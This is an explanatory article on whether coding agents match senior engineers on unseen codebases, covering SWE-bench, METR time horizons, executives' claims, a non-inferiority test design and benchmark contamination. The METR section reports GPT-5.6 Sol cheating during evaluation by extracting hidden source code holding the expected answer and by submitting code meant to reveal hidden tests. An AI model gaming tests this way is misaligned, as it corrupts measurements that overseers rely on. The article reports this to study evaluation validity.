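# AI software engineering and the claim of parity with senior engineers on novel codebases

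## Coding agents, their benchmarks and the rise in scores

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, using them to read a codebase, edit files and run commands until it marks the task as done. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools and instructions and sets limits on steps or time. The agent receives a ticket, which is a short written description of a bug or a feature that users want, and produces a pull request, which is a proposed change to the codebase. A maintainer, an engineer who knows that codebase well, reviews the change and decides whether to merge it.

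Researchers compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program can grade. In October 2023, the best model solved about 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench, which became the standard benchmark for work in whole repositories. By February 2026, the best score on a curated subset of SWE-bench was about 81%. Scores like these have led some people in the industry to claim that coding agents are on par with senior engineers. But companies expect senior engineers to be useful in codebases they have never seen, and it is much less clear how well agents do in novel codebases, meaning ones absent from the model's training data.

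### What an agent does with a ticket

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) described one of the first such agents in enough detail to follow it turn by turn. Later agents have stronger models and more tools but use the same loop. Each turn, the model writes a little reasoning and one command. The harness runs the command on a copy of the repository and adds the output to the text the model receives on its next turn.

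SWE-agent spent its first few turns finding the fault, either by writing a small script to reproduce the bug or by searching the repository for file and function names from the ticket. A search returned at most 50 matches, and if it found more, the harness prompted the agent to narrow the query. The file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. These limits matter because everything the harness returns takes up room in the model's input, and irrelevant text makes the later turns worse. On a set of 300 tasks, replacing the 100-line viewer with one that showed whole files cut the share of solved tasks from 18.0% to 12.7%.

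The agent then edits the code with a command that takes a first line, a last line and the replacement text. In one published run, the agent was working in a 3,093-line file of equation-solving code and replaced lines 404 to 407 with a version that checks whether all the powers in an equation are the same. A syntax checker examines every edit first, and if the edit would break the file, the harness discards it and returns the error message. With GPT-4 Turbo as the model, 51.7% of runs contained at least one failed edit.

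The agent then runs its script again, reads the result and goes back to editing. From the fifth turn on, editing and running Python were the two most common actions. When the model judges the job finished, it submits the difference between the original and edited files as its answer. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps and cost a median of $1.21, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21 steps and $2.52, so Yang and colleagues doubted that bigger budgets would make many more runs succeed. About half of the failures they classified were fixes that were wrong or too narrow.

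### How SWE-bench makes a task from a resolved issue

GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects, calls tickets "issues" and publicly records which pull request resolved which issue. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned that record into test questions in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the fix, and discarded candidates that would not install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

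The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it was just before the fix, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces a very small example from the web framework Django. The issue reports that Django's username check accepts a name with an invisible line break at the end. A human fixed this by replacing the end-of-text symbol in two search patterns. That change is the reference solution, or gold patch.

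To grade an agent's answer, the benchmark's software applies it to the repository and runs two groups of hidden tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. In the Django example, such a test might submit a name with a trailing line break and check that Django rejects it. Tests in the second group, such as a check that Django accepts ordinary names, passed before the fix and must still pass after it. They catch changes that fix the bug but break something else. An answer counts only if every test in both groups passes.

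Most SWE-bench tasks are larger than the Django one, though the change required is usually small. The average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, while the average reference solution changes about 33 lines in one or two files. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the code to change.

### The scores since 2023

The series starts with Anthropic's Claude 2, which solved 1.96% of SWE-bench in October 2023. Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to pick files that resembled the issue, pasted them into the model's input and asked for a finished change in one go, so Claude 2 was not running as an agent. At one common setting, the search found none of the files that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. Even when given exactly the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%.

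In May 2024 SWE-agent reached 12.47% on the same 2,294 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The same model had scored 1.31% with the keyword search. The more than ninefold increase came from letting the model look around the codebase, run code and try again, so part of the climb from 2% does not reflect growth in the models' ability.

In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, for which experienced engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, three engineers to each, and kept 500 that seemed fair and well specified. At launch, OpenAI reported a score of 33.2% for its own GPT-4o. Part of the rise from 12.47% came from removing tasks that no one could have passed, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The best score on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores because many of the remaining tasks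 had faulty tests and the leading models had memorised some of the solutions.

How far each score can be trusted depends partly on who ran the test. Academic groups produced the 1.96% and 12.47% scores, in the SWE-bench and SWE-agent papers, by testing models that other organisations had built. The 33.2% is a developer's result for its own product. OpenAI does not name the models that scored 74.9% and 80.9%, but scores on this benchmark had become a standard part of model releases, where developers test their own models and generally choose the harness.

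Many developers moved on to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, frontier models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A similar gain on the Verified set had taken far longer. OpenAI does not identify the models that got these two scores or who tested them. In the same article, it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark because it judged about 30% of the tasks broken.

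The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, has run SWE-bench Pro itself with one simple command-line harness for every model. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* puts OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 50.5%, compared with the 57.7% that OpenAI reported. When CAIS ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, it scored 54.7%. The same change of harness raised the smallest model in that family from 37.4% to 52.1%. Developers' reported scores are not always higher than independent ones. Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 56.7% in the CAIS run. A lead of a few points between two models therefore probably means little unless both ran in the same harness.

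The newest systems are being compared on a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%. These figures appear to come from Anthropic's launch material. They show that scores on some coding benchmarks can still rise, but the tasks differ from SWE-bench's, so 66.4% cannot be compared directly with 80.3%.

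### The time horizon

Percentage scores cannot rise above 100, and each benchmark has its own scale. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure with no such limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time skilled humans need, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

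They assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and security. The shortest took a person a few seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?), and one of the longer ones, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, took eight hours. Skilled people worked through most of the tasks against the clock. The researchers then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results:

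p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fit gives each model a β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and an h, which is its time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, and the results on individual tasks vary widely. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always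 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A 50% success rate is low for anyone who wants to rely on the result. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. If the ratio is five, the formula implies that a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success completes 12-minute tasks 80% of the time and two-hour tasks a little over a third of the time.

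In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and estimated the horizons afresh:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
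| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. The last point in this series is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on 8 May 2026 with a measurement of at least 16 hours. METR warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this result reflects the limit of the tasks more than the model's ability.

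The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. The original paper reported a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to 2025. The January 2026 figures give 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Some of that acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. The old suite gave 109 days for the period since 2024. The new suite raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and lowered GPT-4's by 35%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better but acknowledges that a slightly different set of tasks would produce a slightly different trend.

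Equal steps on this scale also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. They found that difficulty for models hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the early progress after GPT-4 somewhat less impressive, but not the later progress. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the estimates have grown exponentially.

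The scale is least reliable at the top. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those; the other times are estimates. With so few long tasks, a handful of results can greatly change a strong model's horizon, as happened in June 2026 when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another case, it included code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests.

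METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. If cheating attempts count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but this removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and widens the interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours. METR regards none of these numbers as robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-run trend that Sol was not far beyond its contemporaries. That is sensible, but it means METR was by then partly relying on the trend to interpret the measurement, rather than using the measurement to assess the trend.

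METR has since turned to harder and less tidy work. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which METR (2026) summarised on the day of the model's release, used five tasks focused on AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a suite with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR's staff asked them to design new evaluations, the staff found none of the designs useful.

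### Known tasks and unseen code

Measured progress can differ from one set of coding tasks to another. When Kwa and colleagues computed time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models of the same period. They suspect the difference comes from SWE-bench's time labels, which are annotators' estimates of how long a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the codebase. These estimates may understate the time an outsider needs for the easier tasks. Models' growing familiarity with public code could produce the same pattern, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

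The tasks in METR's own suite are self-contained and precisely specified, so they leave out much of the work of learning a large repository. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness" and found that, among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, though performance improved at a similar pace on messy and clean tasks. They did not rule out slower improvement on the work software engineers do in their jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data on internal work at OpenAI and Google to argue that improvement on such work is much slower than on the benchmarks, and that the gap is widening.

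The 12 projects in SWE-bench are popular packages, and their code, issues and fixes were public before anyone tested a model on them. The rise in scores from 2% to 81% is not enough to tell whether performance on a private codebase that no model has seen rose by the same amount or by much less.

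## Turning "as good as a senior engineer" into a testable claim

People who say that coding agents match senior engineers rarely specify whether they mean on codebases the model has never seen, and they often leave out many other details that a test would need. Some of the best-known claims were also narrower in their original wording than in the versions that spread.

### What people have claimed

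At OpenAI's DevDay conference in October 2025, the engineering lead for Codex, the company's coding agent, announced that "Codex is now a senior engineer." The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2025), who quoted the line after watching the recordings, thought nobody in the industry had publicly given an AI that rank before. Until then, AI had usually been compared to junior engineers, who need supervision. To support the claim, Tunguz cites internal OpenAI figures showing that 92% of technical staff used Codex daily, up from 50% in July, and that they shipped 70% more pull requests a week. He adds that one engineer had let it work alone for seven hours. These figures show that engineers use Codex a lot and produce more with it, but none comes from a comparison of Codex with an engineer doing the same task.

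Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has made the most quoted claims of 2026. In January, Fortune (2026) reported him saying that he had not made even small edits by hand for over two months, and had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before. In February, he said on a podcast that coding was "largely solved", then added "at least for the kind of programming that I do", according to a transcript on the site Versolexis. The podcast's own page, Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*, advertises an explanation of why Cherny believes coding is "solved" but omits his qualification.

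Cherny later complained that people took the remark out of context. In May he told the technology newsletter Platformer that he works on small, fairly simple codebases. He said coding is "not solved yet" for customers such as NASA, whose codebases are very large and complicated, and that the model still makes mistakes there (*Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*). But in February he had dropped the qualifier himself moments after giving it, when he called coding "pretty much solved" and predicted that within a few months this would become increasingly true of every kind of codebase.

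At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that "we might be six to 12 months away" from the model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end", which includes much more than writing code. He began the sentence with "I think, I don't know", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. His forecast was for some time between July 2026 and January 2027. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "we're already almost there for software engineering".

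A follow-up question narrowed an earlier claim of Amodei's. He had predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months, and later told the businessman Marc Benioff that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, judged in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that news reports of a company-wide 90% were a reasonable summary of the conversation, but that the figure was probably wrong. Redwood thought it held only for some teams.

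All three men work for companies that sell coding agents. They also see more of the agents' work than most people do, and two of them stated the limits of their claims when asked.

### Ewerlöf's objection

Alex Ewerlöf, a developer who adopted coding agents early and has built his own harness, argues in *Coding is NOT solved* (2026) that "coding is solved" misdescribes what engineers do. He sees code as a by-product of reaching clarity about a system. An engineer who hands the typing to an agent still needs that clarity, because somebody has to work out what went wrong when the system fails. On his view, nobody can take responsibility for something they do not understand, so a company that delegates the understanding has lost ownership of its software. The agent cannot become the owner, because no court can fine or imprison it and the law holds a person accountable for what a tool does.

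Ewerlöf allows that some code doesn't need to be read, such as a script for personal use or a prototype that shows an idea can work. In healthcare, finance or aviation, where a mistake can lose money or kill people, he argues that engineers should spend more time understanding code as the risk rises. In his view, the risk also depends on how many people use the system and how quickly someone would notice and contain a failure.

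No benchmark result could settle the point about accountability, because even an agent that outperformed every engineer could not be imprisoned. The need for an accountable person means that one part of the senior engineer's job stays with a human, however good the agent's changes are. It does not show that those changes are worse than a colleague's, since senior engineers already merge and answer for code that their colleagues wrote.

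Other claims in the essay can be tested. Ewerlöf says that most of the cost of software comes after it is created, in maintenance, reliability and security, and that in his experience agents still make mistakes about what the code is supposed to do. He offers little measurement to support either claim and warns that many of his points are opinions.

The companies accept more of this than their slogans suggest. Two months after the DevDay announcement, *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025), published on OpenAI's site, described a way of working that keeps humans "fully accountable for every line that ships". Cherny said in the February podcast that Claude reviews every pull request at Anthropic and that a person then checks it, except for prototypes that will never run anywhere. So the disagreement is over how much of an engineer's work remains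 once an agent writes the code.

### Four gaps in the claims

To test any of these claims, a researcher needs to know which engineers the agent is supposed to match, on which codebases, at which tasks, and by what measure. The original statements include very little of this.

| Claim | Which engineer | Which codebases | Which tasks | Equal in what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex lead, October 2025 | "Senior", with no definition | Not stated | Not stated, apart from paperwork | Not stated |
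| Cherny, February and May 2026 | Not stated | The small, fairly new ones he works on | Writing code | Not stated |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Software engineers in general | Not stated | "Most, maybe all", end to end | Not stated |

Companies award the title "senior" by different standards, and the title doesn't indicate whether an engineer knows the code. The same engineer can be much slower in an unfamiliar codebase than in one they maintain. A claim of parity must also specify whether the comparison is with the median senior engineer or the best, because a company with an unusually hard problem will look for the best.

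Amodei argues that an agent's unfamiliarity with a codebase hardly matters. He told Patel that he seldom hears users of Claude Code complain that it does not know their codebase. A new employee might need six months to understand the code, he said, whereas the model gets what it needs by reading the code into its input. Patel suggested that coding is a special case, because a codebase is a written record of much that a worker would otherwise have to learn on the job. If Amodei is right, an agent in a new codebase should perform nearly as well as the maintainers and easily beat human newcomers. His evidence is weak, though, because it comes from people who chose to use the tool on work they thought it might manage. An agent also cannot learn the reasons for a design choice from the code if nobody wrote them down.

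Another choice is whether the engineers in the comparison may use AI. Cherny told Platformer that when he asked a couple of hundred startup founders whether a model wrote none of their code, one raised a hand. A comparison with unaided engineers tests whether the agent can match human skill. If the engineers use agents too, it tests whether a human adds anything to the agent. An agent could match unaided engineers and still do worse than engineers who use agents.

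Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*, an account of a talk at the Paris startup campus, reports that Cherny considers coding essentially solved for codebases that resemble the model's training data, such as those using the common web tools React and TypeScript. He expected most mainstream codebases to reach that level within months. Novelty is a matter of degree, since a company's private React application could be absent from the training data and still resemble thousands of public ones. Another reason Cherny's own experience is a poor guide to unfamiliar code is that Claude had been writing all of Claude Code for over six months when he spoke to Platformer, so much of the code it reads there is its own.

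The range of tasks the claim covers is just as unsettled. An engineer given a written ticket knows what is wrong, but one diagnosing a fault may have only a symptom. Design means choosing between several workable solutions, and operations means keeping the system running. Before any of that, someone decides what is worth building. Patel and Amodei disagreed about where the job stops. Patel counted long memos about a grand vision as part of software engineering, while Amodei counted design documents but assigned the vision to the company.

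Agents do some work beyond tickets. In the Versolexis transcript, Cherny describes a fault that made Claude Code use more and more memory until it crashed. He was searching for the cause by hand in a snapshot of the program's memory when a newer colleague asked Claude Code to find it. The agent took the same kind of snapshot, wrote a small tool to analyse it, located the fault and submitted a fix before Cherny could. This is a direct comparison with a senior engineer on a codebase he maintains, but it is a single case picked by the head of the product, and nobody kept a list of the cases where the engineer did better.

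Finally, the claim needs a measure. In June Cherny suggested comparing the agent's cost with an engineer's cost for the same work (Fortune, 2026). He also recommended internal "shootouts" in which one team gets Claude Code, another does not, and the company compares their delivery speed, security and polish. Such a trial would help a company decide whether to buy the tool, but it cannot show parity, because both teams include human engineers. An agent much worse than any of them could still save its team time. The 70% rise in pull requests at OpenAI cannot show parity for the same reason.

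An agent can also do better than an engineer on some measures of quality, reliability, time and cost, and worse on others. It might produce acceptable changes as often as the engineer does, at a tenth of the cost, but make a disastrous change every few hundred tickets where the engineer makes one in several thousand. A bank and a games studio should draw opposite conclusions from these results, which a single combined score would hide.

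### Tasks and jobs

Task parity means that an agent and an engineer produce equally good results when given the same assignment. Job parity means that a company could give the agent a senior engineer's job without creating extra work for colleagues or being worse off. That job includes identifying the work as well as doing it, remembering for months why decisions were made, and answering for the system when it fails.

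Amodei himself separates the two. In the interview with Patel he laid out a series of increasingly strong claims about AI and engineering:

- The model writes 90% of the lines of code.
- It writes all of them.
- It does 90% of engineers' tasks end to end, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
- It does all of today's tasks.
- Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

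He called the share of lines "a very weak criterion" and said people had wrongly taken his forecast about it to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He argued that even a model that did all of today's tasks would not put engineers out of work, because they could move to new, higher-level tasks.

Simple arithmetic shows why output of code is a poor guide to the rest. Cherny told Platformer that typing code used to take up perhaps half of his day. The other half went on talking to users, planning, debugging and thinking through how things worked. If s is the share of working time that an agent takes over and k is how many times faster it does that share, then the engineer's whole job speeds up by a factor of

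1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If coding takes half the time on a job (s = 1/2), an agent that writes code ten times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of about 1.8. An agent that writes code instantly speeds it up by a factor of 2, which is the most that better coding alone can achieve.

Two estimates from Anthropic in February 2026 are even further apart. Cherny said that pull requests per engineer had risen by 200% over the past year. Amodei guessed that coding models gave an overall speed-up of "maybe" 15 to 20%, compared with about 5% six months before. Neither published a method, and the two numbers measure different things, so they may both be right. But if Amodei's guess is right, using pull requests to measure the overall speed-up would overstate it about tenfold.

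Anthropic was also still hiring developers. Asked why, Cherny said that "someone has to prompt the Claudes", talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next (Willison, 2026). Most of those duties never reach an agent as a ticket, so even a perfect score on tickets would be weak evidence that an agent could do them. Task parity is much easier to test, and an agent that lacks it on ordinary tickets is unlikely to have job parity.

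### Parity as a formal condition

An agent and a group of engineers will almost never have exactly the same average score, so a test of parity has to allow for a small difference. Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to know whether a cheaper or safer drug works about as well as the standard one. They use a non-inferiority trial, which asks whether the new treatment is worse by more than an amount they have agreed to tolerate. Applied to coding agents, the condition is

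μ_AI − μ_H > −δ

Here μ_AI is the agent's mean score on the chosen tasks, μ_H is the human group's mean score on the same tasks, and δ (delta) is the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as parity. Suppose maintainers would merge 70% of the engineers' changes and 66% of the agent's, a difference of −4 points. The agent has parity if the margin is 5 points, but not if it is 3.

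The researchers therefore have to fix the margin, δ, before they see any results. Someone who picks it afterwards can turn almost any shortfall into parity, or deny parity to an agent that is only slightly behind. The margin should depend on the consequences of a shortfall. In Ewerlöf's examples, a team that builds prototypes might reasonably accept 15 points, whereas the makers of hospital software might accept 1.

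A low price is not a good reason to widen the margin. A company may sensibly buy an agent that is 20 points worse and costs a fiftieth as much, but calling that parity would mislead the next buyer, whose failures cost more. Setting a separate condition for each measure that matters is cleaner. For working time or cost, where lower is better, the inequality changes direction, so the agent's mean may exceed the human mean by no more than the margin.

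A non-inferiority test also puts the burden of proof on whoever claims parity. A small trial may show no statistically clear difference between agent and engineers only because it had too few tasks to detect one. That result is much weaker than evidence that any difference is smaller than δ. The more the scores vary, the more tasks and codebases a trial needs.

### Why an average over codebases is not enough

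The condition above compares two means, and a mean can hide large failures. Take an invented example with ten codebases. On seven of them the agent scores 10 points higher than the engineers, and on the other three it scores 20 points lower. The average difference is

(7 × 10 − 3 × 20) / 10 = +1

The agent is 1 point ahead overall, so it passes whatever margin is allowed. But a company whose code resembles the three bad cases would get an agent that is 20 points worse than a senior engineer. If those three are the old, unusual, private systems and the other seven are ordinary web applications, the average hides how poorly the agent does on novel codebases.

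The average also depends on the mix of codebases. If the agent trails on a share w of them, the mean difference is 10 × (1 − w) − 20 × w, or 10 − 30w. A share of 30% gives the +1 above. At one third the agent and the engineers are level, and at one half the agent is 5 points behind, which fails a margin of 5, although the agent itself hasn't changed. Someone who wanted a favourable result could get one, perhaps without noticing, by including more web applications.

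Unequal numbers of tickets per codebase have the same effect. If the seven good codebases supplied 100 tickets each and the three bad ones 20 each, an average over all tickets would put the agent 7.6 points ahead. Popular, well-documented projects tend to yield more usable tickets, so this imbalance could easily arise. Averaging within each codebase first, and then across codebases, prevents this distortion.

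A reasonable rule keeps the condition on the average and also limits how many codebases may show a large shortfall. Requiring parity on every codebase separately would be too strict, since even two equally good engineers would score differently on some codebases if, for example, one knows databases and the other graphics.

### A testable version of the claim

"Codex is now a senior engineer" is short enough to rewrite in full. The version below narrows it to task parity on written tickets and fills each of the four gaps:

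> A named coding agent, in a named harness and with a fixed budget, works without human help on written tickets for bug fixes and small features. The tickets come from professionally maintained codebases that are absent from the model's training data. Senior engineers who are new to these codebases and work without AI receive the same tickets, documents and deadline of one working day. Maintainers review every pull request without knowing who or what wrote it. The share of the agent's pull requests that they judge mergeable is less than 5 percentage points below the engineers' share, averaged across codebases with equal weight. The agent's shortfall is less than 10 points in at least nine out of ten codebases.

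Another researcher could defend different numbers, provided they were fixed in advance. Newcomers are the natural comparison because an agent, like a new hire, starts without knowing the company's code. Comparing the agent with maintainers instead would test a stronger claim. The measure is the share of changes that are mergeable, which means they pass the tests, don't break existing behaviour, stay within the request and fit the codebase. Time, cost and the number of seriously harmful changes need to be reported separately.

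A testable claim names the agent and harness, because AI developers replace their models every few months and scores depend on the harness. The choice of codebases also limits the claim. If they are all web applications, a pass supports parity only on web applications.

This statement covers a wider range of codebases than Cherny claimed for his own work in May, but far fewer tasks than Amodei's forecast does. An agent could therefore satisfy it and still be unable to run a system or decide what to build.

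The agent in the invented example would fail. Its average lead of 1 point meets the condition on the mean, but its shortfall is under 10 points in only seven of ten codebases. Its developer could legitimately claim parity on those seven alone if the researchers had named the group beforehand, say as all the codebases built with React, and set a margin for it. Picking the seven after seeing the scores would be the same mistake as choosing δ after the trial.

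## Choosing codebases the model has not seen

The companies behind the leading models rarely disclose their training data, so outside researchers cannot look up whether a codebase is novel to a model. To test parity, they have to pick codebases the model is unlikely to have seen, then check for signs that it was trained on them.

### Degrees of novelty

A task can be new to a model in a weaker or a stronger sense. The table lists kinds of tasks from least to most novel.

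| Task | What it rules out | What may still help the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public repository, public fix | Nothing | Memory of the code, the ticket and the fix | Almost none, since a program can collect thousands |
| Public repository, fix made after the training cutoff | Memory of the fix | Memory of the code | The tasks go stale with the next model |
| Public repository, unpublished change | Memory of the fix, even for later models while it stays secret | Memory of the code | Engineers must write every change and its tests |
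| Private codebase | Memory of the code | Resemblance to public code | Owners must grant access, and outsiders cannot check the result |
| Language or system with little public code | Most of the help from resemblance | General programming skill | Suitable codebases and engineers are scarce |

Only private codebases and systems with little public code are fully novel. A recent or unpublished change to a public repository is a new task, but the model may have trained on much of the surrounding code.

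Recent fixes are the easiest unseen tasks to find. The training cutoff is the date of the newest material in a model's training data, but developers often keep adjusting a model after that date, so it is safer to use fixes made after its release. Few such tasks are available, though. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) got 110 tasks newer than OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini from the March 2026 set of SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent GitHub issues.

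An unpublished change protects the task for longer. ExpertCrowd-SWE uses unpublished changes to public repositories. Disguising a published change is easier but protects the task less. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) takes 34 of its 80 coding tasks from real public commits, which the Tencent team rewrote as vague requests from people such as product managers. Searching the web for the request no longer leads to the fix. The team acknowledges that a model may still have seen the original commit, and future models can train on the tasks and solutions because the team publicly released all of them.

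A private codebase is novel only while it stays private. To test a hosted model on it, researchers have to send the code to the model's developer and rely on the developer's promise not to train on it.

Code in a company's own programming language would be even harder for a model because it would have few similar examples to draw on. But few senior engineers outside the company could serve as the human comparison, and the result would poorly predict how well the agent does on ordinary web applications.

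### OpenAI's probes of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's first evidence of contamination in SWE-bench Verified was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. One of them was django-14725, whose hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`. The ticket does not explicitly ask for that parameter, so an engineer working from the ticket alone could write a sound solution and still fail by giving the parameter another name.

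GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows how it got round this. It recalled an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and noticed that the repository was a 2022 development version of Django 4.1. It concluded that the code might predate the parameter and that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes. A line of this later documentation supplied the one detail the ticket left out, so the model did not need to have memorised the fix itself. Memory is especially valuable on tasks with this kind of faulty test, because skill alone cannot pass it.

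To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, reference solution and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out task-specific information from the other model, and could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the answer contained, from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 had been given the solution, a second judge checked the strong cases to make sure its prompts had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples that the company published.

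All three models reproduced parts of the solution or the task description for some tasks. Gemini's published example is the most convincing. It was given only the identifier of the Django username task, and it returned details of the ticket word for word, the corrected search patterns and the line numbers of the change.

GPT-5.2 had more help. Its hint was that Django "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", and a good engineer could guess that the fix adds a check for a missing username. But the model's answer also checked for a missing password, as the reference solution does, and nothing in the hint suggested that.

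When asked about a change to Astropy, an astronomy package, Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method and quoted a comment and the four lines of code beneath it. The published fix deletes those lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix. The answer shows that Opus had memorised part of the file, but it is weaker evidence that Opus had seen the fix.

OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence, so the study cannot show how many points of a model's score come from memory. OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference solution word for word.

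### Separating memory of tasks from memory of code

An earlier study looked for the same effect, using comparison groups that OpenAI's study lacks. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the text of an issue and the name of the repository, and asked which file needed changing. The models could not see any code or a list of files. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

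Some issues mention the file, and a model that knows a popular project might infer it for the others. So Liang and colleagues repeated the test on other sets of tasks. o3's accuracy fell to 69% on tasks from the original SWE-bench that are not in Verified, 59% on newer issues from the same 12 repositories, and 55% on issues from seven other popular Python projects. They write that the highest score any model reached on those other projects was 53%, but their chart shows scores up to 56%. Removing the issues that mention a file or an import lowered all four of o3's scores but left them in the same order.

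The drop from 76% to 59% within the same repositories suggests that the models memorized specific benchmark tasks. But 59% is very high for a model that cannot see the code. Most of these newer issues postdate the original benchmark but not necessarily the models' training, so some may also have been in the training data. Even so, the result shows why an unpublished change to a famous project is a weak test of novelty, because the model may be able to predict where the relevant code is before it opens a file.

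Liang and colleagues also deleted the functions that a fix would change and asked eight of the models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also appeared in the real code. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on the other projects. In a third test, the models received only the code just before a change and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus exactly matched at least one changed passage in 31.6% of Verified tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. This test had no comparison set, and some matches may be good guesses, since about a third of Verified tasks require changing only one or two lines.

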